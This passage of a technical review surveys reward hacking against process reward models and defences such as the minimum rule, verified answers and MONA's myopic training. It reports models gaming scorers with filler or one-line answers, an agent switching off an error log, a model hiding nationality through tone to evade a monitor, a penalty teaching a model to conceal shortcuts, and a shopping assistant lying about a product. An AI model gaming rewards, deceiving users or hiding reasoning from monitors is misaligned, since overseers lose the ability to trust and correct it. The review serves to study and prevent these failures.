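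These figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they do not reflect the later decline in runs that used only the PRM. At step 270, the PRM's rewards for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment with the PRM alone and concluded that taking the minimum delays exploitation of the PRM but does not prevent it. The run with checked answers on a tenth of the problems remained stable.

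### Planning, one long step and "Happy Birthday"

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the PRM. When the step scores were summed, the model planned its solution but never carried it out. In the rotation example, stopping after the three planning steps would have earned $0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71$, more than the 2.54 for the whole answer.

The minimum takes credit away from the planning steps in that answer, but it does not remove the advantage of stopping early. The lowest score among the planning steps is 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the whole answer. A further step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model trained on the minimum alone can do well by writing very little. The models eventually began to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM gave these openings high scores because it reads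 from left to right and could not take into account that no solution would follow. Checking some final answers solved this problem, since these responses never match the correct answer.

In the remaining case, the models wrote the whole solution as a single step. The incentive to do this came from the baseline, not from the PRM or the minimum.

### Incentives from baselines and normalisation

The baseline was the average reward per step in the other answers to the same problem. The program subtracted it from each step's reward and summed the results. If the average is 0.2 and the minimum is 0.8, an answer of three steps receives $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. With the same minimum, an answer of eight steps receives −0.8 and an answer of one step receives 0.6.

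The total subtracted depended on how many steps the model wrote, so the subtraction penalized each step and was not a true baseline. Cheng and colleagues instead subtract one average return from every token. They compute this average by dividing by the fixed maximum answer length, not by the answers' actual lengths.

Normalising the step scores can have the opposite effect. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's mean step score, divides by the standard deviation and adds up the results for all later steps. If the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a correct but difficult step scored 0.80 becomes −2, and each filler step scored 0.95 becomes +1. Adding three fillers therefore raises the total from −2 to +1. When Gao and colleagues tried this normalisation, accuracy on MATH fell from 29.7 per cent after two epochs to 12.4 per cent after five.

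Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small leftover gap between answers. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, but half of them end on a filler step, and the summed differences are 0.45 for one half and 0.40 for the other. GRPO's normalisation turns these into +1 and −1, the same gap as between correct and incorrect answers in an evenly divided group. With only a final reward, a group of all correct answers would produce no update.

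Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies for excessive length by adding pointless text to solutions and computing the rewards. Dividing the sum by the number of steps, which gives the mean, and penalising length both favoured solutions that repeated their last sentence often enough. With the length penalty, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps could also still raise the return.

### Repetition that the verifier accepted

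PURE could fail even with some verified answers. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward but doubled the weight of the PRM. For 360 steps, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, the model produced some answers that reached the correct result but were highly repetitive or ran up to the length limit. The verifier checked only the result, so it accepted these answers and training reinforced the repetition. Rewards and accuracy collapsed at step 365.

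The team tried to give such answers a reward of zero, using a program that detected repeated text. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. The PRM did not detect the repetition either, since its training data contained no examples of it. A repeated correct step is still correct, so the repetition did not lower the minimum score or make the final answer wrong.

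### Tests of the minimum in 2026

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu et al., 2026) compares the minimum with the mean in medicine. Its method, PROSE, trains a model on multiple-choice questions without using the correct answers. A medical PRM scores each reasoning step, and the lowest score becomes the reward for the whole answer. Training with the minimum raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Training with the mean lowered it by 0.9 points, even though the reward came close to its maximum of 1. This can happen because, as in the filler example, easy steps can raise the mean without improving the weakest step.

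The minimum needed a safeguard here too, because training could otherwise favour well-reasoned answers that never chose an option. PROSE therefore gives a reward of zero to any answer from which it cannot extract a choice. With both rules, Llama-3.1-8B's average score over four sets of questions rose from 63.5 to 74.0 per cent. PROSE gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so this result supports using the minimum to grade whole answers but is not evidence for finer credit assignment.

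Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE's minimum rule with two PRMs. One was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The other was trained on the same solutions without those labels, using a language model's estimates of where the first mistake occurred. Models trained with the human-labeled PRM exploited it so quickly that some runs could not be evaluated. Exploitation was rarer and usually milder with the unsupervised PRM. Since both used the same rule, the difference came from the PRMs. This weakens the claim that summation is the main cause of exploitation.

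The minimum also depends on a single score, so one scoring error can determine the whole reward. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2 per cent of correct steps, the chance of at least one such error is 18 per cent in a solution with 10 correct steps and 87 per cent in one with 100. Long correct answers would then usually receive a low reward, which again favours short answers. The minimum also penalises an answer that makes a mistake and openly corrects it as heavily as one that leaves it uncorrected. In the sum of differences, the rise in score after the correction cancels the earlier drop.

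Taking the minimum over separate goals has not proved safe either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) used one reward for correct answers and another for brevity. Under seven rules for combining them, including a sum and a minimum, performance ended at 0.38 to 0.44 of the reference level. In one set-up with the minimum, the secondary reward reached its maximum of 1.000 while the main reward was 0.125.

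### Alternatives to a plain sum or minimum

Rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer, raise the same problem as step scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the usual method, a weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. If one vital criterion has a weight of 3 and five easy ones have a weight of 1 each, an answer that meets only the easy ones still scores 5/8. The paper's alternative groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This works like a minimum within each group and a weighted sum across groups, so a failure loses the credit for its own group but not for the others.

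*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a product that no single fault can reduce to zero. A score for useful steps, $S_u$, is multiplied by a factor for each of four kinds of low-value or flawed step and by a factor for length:

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_{k}(1-\lambda_k r_k)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\ln(N+1)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of steps with fault $k$, $\lambda_k$ is the weight of that fault, $N$ is the length and $\alpha$ is the strength of the length penalty. If the scorer marks five of eight steps as redundant and $\lambda_k$ is 0.5, the reward falls by 31 per cent. Because the length factor multiplies the score for useful steps, an answer with no useful content gets no reward for being short. This would remove the reward for "Happy Birthday" if the scorer marks the phrase as useless.

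A developer can also stop using step rewards before the model learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with an added reward for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. With a fixed weight on this added reward, the agent did worse than with the final reward alone on all but one type of task. After update 30, the added reward kept rising while the final reward fell, probably because the agent spent too many of its limited turns on inspection and reflection. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 avoided the decline. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, only slightly higher than the 0.559 for the final reward alone.

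## How models exploit errors in a step scorer

No rule for combining step scores can make up for wrong scores. Every trained scorer overrates some bad steps. These may do little harm while they are rare in the model's outputs, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring steps more likely, so the overrated ones become common. A scorer's accuracy on the original model's outputs is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on the trained model's outputs.

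A step scorer's errors can also affect a single output many times. Suppose a scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 50 step scores, and all candidate steps are equally good. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77. Generating 16 complete outputs and keeping the one with the highest total inflates that total by $1.77\sqrt{50}$, or about 12.5 points, on average. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates at every step inflates it by $1.77 \times 50$, or about 88 points. Real differences in quality add up in the same way, so choosing at every step accumulates both good steps and overrated steps about seven times faster than choosing among complete outputs.

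Many of these scores are for unfinished work unlike anything in the scorer's training data. A PRM learns mostly from serious attempts at solutions, but a model in training can produce a plan that leads nowhere, as PURE's models did. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They add that PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning because their signals are noisier, perhaps for lack of step labels.

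### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how exploitation grows with training. Human judgements cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by which one the large model scored higher. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which stood in for true quality.

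Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. True quality followed one formula for best-of-$n$, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploitation reduces it, with different values for each method. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning, then falls while the small model's score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which made the peak later and higher.

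Random errors alone would not produce this decline. If the measured score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of measured score brings an average gain in true quality of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

This is less than a point but never negative, so the observed fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the model's outputs become less like the scorer's training data.

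Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. For a scorer trained on $M$ comparisons and a model allowed a KL divergence of $K$, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model no longer raises the limit. More data helps only slowly: with $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by 38 per cent. Their experiments, which used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of answers, fitted a curve of this shape closely. Neither study scored individual steps, so the curves do not show how much sooner a step scorer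 would reach the peak.

### Training against a known truth

In both studies, the stand-in for true quality was a trained model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task in which a program can compute the true quality of an explanation exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The language model must state the decision and name the features that caused it. The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for the program to find all the smallest sets of features that force the decision and compare them with the features the model cites. Citing irrelevant features or leaving out relevant ones lowers the score.

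The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against faulty versions of this score, while the exact version tracked the truth. They had also measured how often each version ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The true score before training was 0.73. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs:

| What the training score measured | Ranking errors | True score after training |
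|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Share of the relevant features cited | 13% | 0.69 |
| The exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Whether the decision is right | 50% | 0.71 |

When trained on the sufficiency score, the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The training score averaged 0.94 on test cases while the true score fell. Rewarding only the decision failed because nearly every answer had the right decision, so all the answers in a group scored the same and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.87.

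At the same rate of ranking errors, scorers that rated explanations too highly did 2.3 times as much damage as those that rated them too low. Overrating rewards a particular bad habit, while underrating mostly wastes effort. Overrating also did more damage in a second implementation, but the size of the damage did not replicate. Training on the sufficiency score instead of the exact score lowered performance by 0.22 points in the original set-up and by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten replications, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. Because the model received a single score per explanation, the experiment concerns errors in judging reasoning, not how credit is divided among steps.

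### Editing solutions to raise their scores

Mathematical PRMs can be tested without training a model against them, by editing solutions and scoring them again. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, made edits that left the final answer unchanged. They used 4,687 solutions, and had planted mistakes in about half of the original pool. The edits added restatements, reordered steps that did not depend on one another, or inserted confident words such as "clearly". The table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10 per cent:

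| PRM | Restatements | Reordering | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Scores can stay steady and still correlate weakly with correctness. RLHFlow's scores barely moved, but their correlation with correctness was only 0.10 to begin with. Scores can also become less informative without rising. Restatements slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, and the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

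Shihab and Afrin (2026) looked for edits that turn a right answer into a wrong one but still raise the score, in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. On 107 correct solutions to school-level problems, they found 44 such edits for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when they averaged the step scores, and the largest gain was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found only one when they used the minimum step score instead. On harder problems, they found 19 using the minimum, but none raised the score by more than about 0.02.

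The false conclusions did not have to be persuasive to raise the average score. In a control experiment, a wrong number followed by contentless padding also raised it, because the high scores for the padding outweighed the low score for the mistake. Wrong numbers, missing steps and swapped terms without padding never raised the average.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, replaced hand-written edits with optimisation. They used the scorer's gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME competition problems. They then added these tokens to eight solutions not used in the search. This raised the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.31 to 0.92. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, where each solution was given its lowest step score, the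 average fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

### Training on PRM scores alone

Qwen's resistance to this attack did not carry over to training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high. The attack with optimised tokens kept the flawed solution in place, so it could not reveal that leaving the solution out works better.

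With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. Rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing their mathematics, lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for it to be evidence of correct reasoning.

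The model was far too weak for these problems, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise almost to its maximum without any improvement in results, but it doesn't show how much the same PRM would harm a capable model. PURE's runs with the PRM alone are better evidence of that harm, since those models first improved and then collapsed.

### Per-step critics in image generation

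Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, argue that a signal for each step can reduce exploitation. In their view, image models overfit a final reward partly because it ignores the denoising process that led to the image. Their method, TDPO, trains a small critic $\hat R$ to predict the final reward from each noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. It credits the next denoising step with

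$$R(x_0, c) - \hat R(x_t, c)$$

and updates the image model separately for each denoising step, 100 times per round of images instead of DDPO's usual two.

The team measured over-optimisation by training Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one reward model and scoring its images with others. At the same level of training reward, TDPO's images scored higher on the other reward models than DDPO's, including for animals that had not appeared in training. DDPO with 100 updates per round learned faster than ordinary DDPO but over-optimised more, so frequent updates do not explain TDPO's advantage. At similar aesthetic scores, DDPO gave even sharks and fish much the same grassy background and sunlight, while TDPO's images varied more.

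Only trained models rated the images in this comparison. Two of them, PickScore and HPSv2, use the same type of image encoder, so they may make the same errors. More importantly, TDPO's credit is the actual final reward minus a prediction made before the step, the same quantity that DPOK uses with its critic. The critic's prediction serves only as a baseline and cannot reward a step by itself. The result is good evidence for step-specific baselines, but it does not show that separate step rewards are safe.

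Later work on images partly supports this. Comparing branches from the same noisy image preserved variety that DDPO lost, but Savani's stepwise credit led by at most a small margin on a test other than its training reward. Liao's team compared TDPO with other methods only on the training reward, so their comparison cannot reveal over-optimisation.

### Signs of exploitation during a run

Several warning signs recur across these experiments:

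- Step scores rise while verified success stalls or falls. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's training score stood at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling the maximum length did not help, because the fault lay in the reward.
- Length drifts in either direction. Tiwari's model shrank its answers to one sentence. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques produced longer and longer ones, and its process reward rose as its outcome reward fell.
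- Repetition increases. The same model wrote identical critiques again and again. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training on a rubric reward raised a measure of repeated phrases in a model's writing from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray symbols appeared in its stories.
- Outputs lose variety, as DDPO's backgrounds did.
- Scores drop when someone rewords an answer without changing its content.

Only a comparison with verified success shows directly that a step scorer's scores have stopped tracking the goal. Longer answers and less varied methods are weaker evidence, because a longer answer may be a more careful one and a model that improves may settle on a few good methods. A developer therefore needs some problems with reliable answers, even when most of the training relies on a step scorer.

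### Defences and the evidence for them

A more accurate scorer delays exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel of judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92 per cent of the time. With the weak judge, the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end, although the panel still rejected some of the points the judge awarded.

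Retraining the scorer on known exploits also helps, but only partly. Shihab and Afrin retrained Qwen's PRM on successful edits, then searched for new exploits on other problems. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent. The worst remaining exploit still raised the score by 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.33 before. They did not train a model against the retrained scorer, which would have been a harder test. For critics that learn during training, Zhang and colleagues found that periodically resetting the critic's active units reduced over-optimisation, while resetting all its units made over-optimisation worse.

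Another defence is to gate step rewards on the verified outcome, so that a step score can change the size of a step's credit but not its sign. The closest test is indirect, because it used OPPO's self-distillation signal instead of a PRM. That method beat GRPO when the final answer set the sign, but did worse than GRPO when the signal alone set it. Gating gives no positive credit to good steps in failed answers. It also does not penalise padding in correct answers, such as the repetition in PURE's correct answers.

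A few verified answers can help even without such a gate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions, and late in training the model's accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10 per cent of the prompts, or just 1 per cent, prevented the collapse.

The case for KL penalties is weaker for text than for images. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, regardless of the penalty's strength, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In image generation, DPOK and Flow-GRPO preserved quality better with a penalty, but Zhang and colleagues found the penalty less effective than resetting the critic.

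In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, stopping training early based on accuracy on held-out problems avoids the collapse. Stopping based on the training reward would not work, because that reward is still rising during the collapse. Early stopping does not fix the scorer's flaws, and it gives up any gains that longer training might have brought.

Developers can also penalise each exploit as it appears. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read training outputs and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. In counselling and creative writing, the penalties let training run longer before quality declined, and they still helped after the reward model was retrained on the same habits.

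Penalizing a model for taking shortcuts can teach it to hide them instead of avoiding them if the penalty applies to the text in which it reveals them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run that accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

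## Training each step only on its own approval

The defences described so far improve the scorer or limit how far training follows it. Developers can also stop crediting earlier steps with later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so it reinforces a harmless-looking step that sets up a later exploit. If developers instead reward each step only on a judgement of that step, made without looking at the result, the exploit's reward doesn't reinforce the step that set it up.

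### Ought's case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising the process AI systems follow in a 2022 essay for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole on its final results. They build a process-based system from steps that people understand, and supervise those steps directly. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

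They argue that training only on outcomes would limit AI's usefulness, because outcomes are hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades. AI would become good at predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead but not 30 years ahead. They also argue that it would create a safety risk, because outcome measures cannot fully distinguish things that are good from things that only seem good, and a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to compromise a sensor than to do the task.

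In Ought's essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that it is hard to keep a process-based system process-based. A developer can almost always improve a system on any single metric by tuning all its parts together, but the parts then no longer have clear individual meanings. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training. They suggest that a process-based system could include an evaluator that rejects such changes, but one reader doubted that developers under commercial pressure would install one. Another reader thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome.

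### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training objective and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Before subtracting any baseline, the two methods credit step $t$ with

$$\text{ordinary return: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{T-1} \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

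Here $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward from the task and $r_t^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores all later rewards, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

The overseer can be a person, a reward model, a language model with written principles or a research team. The agent may explain why its action is a good idea, but the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so one step may contain thousands of tokens. The training program cuts each trajectory into single-step episodes, adds each step's approval to its reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

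### Switching off the error log

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty website in two steps. In the first, it either investigates the fault or switches off the error log, and an overseer rates this choice. In the second, it edits the site, and an automatic check gives a higher reward the fewer errors the log then contains. Investigating leads to a partial repair that earns 0.5. With the log off, the check finds no errors and awards 1.0. The overseer mistakes switching off the log for harmless tidying and rates it only slightly lower than investigating:

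| First step | Approval | Reward for the second step | Credit with the ordinary return | Credit with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the fault | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Switch off the log | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If the agent starts out choosing each option half the time, the average credit is 1.25 with the ordinary return and 0.5 with MONA. Subtracting the corresponding average leaves +0.15 for switching off the log and −0.15 for investigating with the ordinary return, compared with −0.1 for switching off the log and +0.1 for investigating with MONA.

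The ordinary return already includes a step reward that favours the right choice, but the later gain of 0.5 outweighs it. To discourage the exploit, the overseer would have to rate switching off the log more than 0.5 below investigating, which requires some idea of how much the exploit will earn. With MONA, any lower rating is enough, and training reinforces switching off the log only if the overseer rates it higher than investigating. If the overseer gives both choices 0.6, MONA's average update favours neither, while the ordinary return favours the exploit by 0.5.

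Adding step rewards alone therefore makes the signal denser without shortening its horizon. A critic with $\lambda = 0$ looks only one step ahead, but it gives the state with the log off a value of 1.0, so the first step still gets credit for the later reward. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO also credits each step only with its own gain, but it measures that gain with the reward model that scores the final image. MONA combines a short horizon with approval that does not depend on the outcome.

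Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this claim using causal diagrams. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the state and rewards of the current step. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

### Three tests

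Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an exploit required several steps. Two of them used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in those two both training methods received the same rewards, so only the horizon differed.

In the programming experiment, the model first wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was rewarded for the share of test cases it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, it was prompted to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

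After about 500 training steps, the model trained on the ordinary return had learned to write one trivial test case and repeat it ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This result held across ten runs of each method.

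In the second test, which concerned hidden reasoning, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

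The model trained with MONA reached roughly this limit, while the model with ordinary training exceeded it and rarely triggered the monitor. The latter had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

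The monitor's penalty did not cause this concealment. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, so training reached the concealed strategy first.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 4 by 4 squares in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn twice. The approval came from the value function of a policy that solves the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original team's published data for neural-network agents:

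| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that already exploited the camera when training began, about as quickly as it trained a new one. This shows that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

The team designed these small tests to contain an exploit, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. In another test, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but they never settled into collusion under ordinary training, so the team could not tell whether MONA would have prevented it. Still, the first two tests isolate the effect of the horizon well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents, attributes many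 shortcuts in long tasks to rewarding only the final state. In Farquhar's tests, ordinary training led to shortcuts even though every step had its own reward.

### When the overseer cannot foresee what works

MONA's clearest drawback is that it discourages good steps that the overseer cannot recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have learned that move.

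*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that a short-sighted agent can earn zero reward in the worst case. In that case, each decision offers a good action and a decoy, and neither earns a reward within the steps the agent can look ahead. Only the good action earns one, a step later. If the step score ranks the decoy higher, the agent chooses the decoy every time.

MONA's solution is to improve the step score. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. But neither result helps when nobody can tell which action is better without trying it.

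A developer can compromise by crediting each step with the rewards from the next few steps, called the horizon, and using approval for everything beyond them. In Camera Dropbox, noisier approval required a longer horizon for good performance, but too long a horizon brought the exploit back. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without the exploit. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. But in a real task, the developer does not know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

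Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems more capable than those of early 2025, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect most exploits and correct the reward.

### When outcomes return through the approval

Approval that depends on results can undo the benefit of the short horizon. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to make the rewarded decision.

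This excludes many existing step scorers. Farquhar and colleagues consider Math-Shepherd's labels unsuitable because they come from rollouts scored by the final answer. In the safest form of approval they describe, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive form, which they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer judges how useful the action looks if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, an overseer who watches the whole task and adds up the rewards recreates ordinary training. Basing approval on a prediction market could also fail, because traders in the loan test could notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so lead the overseer to approve the exploit.

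Heath tested approval from trained classifiers in Camera Dropbox. Approval was the difference between one classifier's estimate of the probability of intended behaviour and another's estimate of the probability of the exploit. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at most of what it tries has little opportunity to use the exploit. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. The classifiers also learned from examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer cannot recognise the exploit.

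Choosing which trained model to keep can also reintroduce selection for final outcomes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained agents that were supposed to maximize only their current reward. Each agent repeatedly played a game against its own past self, in which cooperating lowered its current reward but raised its reward in the next round, so an agent that maximized only current reward should never cooperate. But when an outer program periodically replaced the worst-performing agents with copies of the best, some learned to cooperate. A developer who trains several models with MONA and keeps the one with the best final results applies the same kind of selection.

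### Exploits within one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider such exploits easier to detect, and advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Even a short step by a very capable agent might be too large for the overseer to judge.

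In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how much damage one response can do. They trained Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant and used a larger model to simulate the customers. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, the true value rose above zero.

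Liang's team therefore wants evaluators to see consequences, while Farquhar's team wants to keep consequences out of the approval. The better choice depends on whether the outcome measure is reliable. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, so seeing the outcome exposes the assistant's lie. In the loan test, the outcome measure rewarded discrimination, so showing it to the overseer would have made the approval worse. Farquhar's team prefers to keep basing approval on foresight and to give overseers better tools for catching single-step exploits.

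Approval must also account for longer-term effects than the usual ratings of chatbot answers do. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that most alignment methods still judge isolated responses, not their effects over a long conversation or on a person's life. Such training has MONA's short horizon but lacks its far-sighted approval. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, rewards for single turns favour agreeing with the user and keeping the conversation going. In one case it cites, a chatbot continued a spiralling story even after the user reported growing stress and asked for a sanity check.

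## Testing whether finer credit helped

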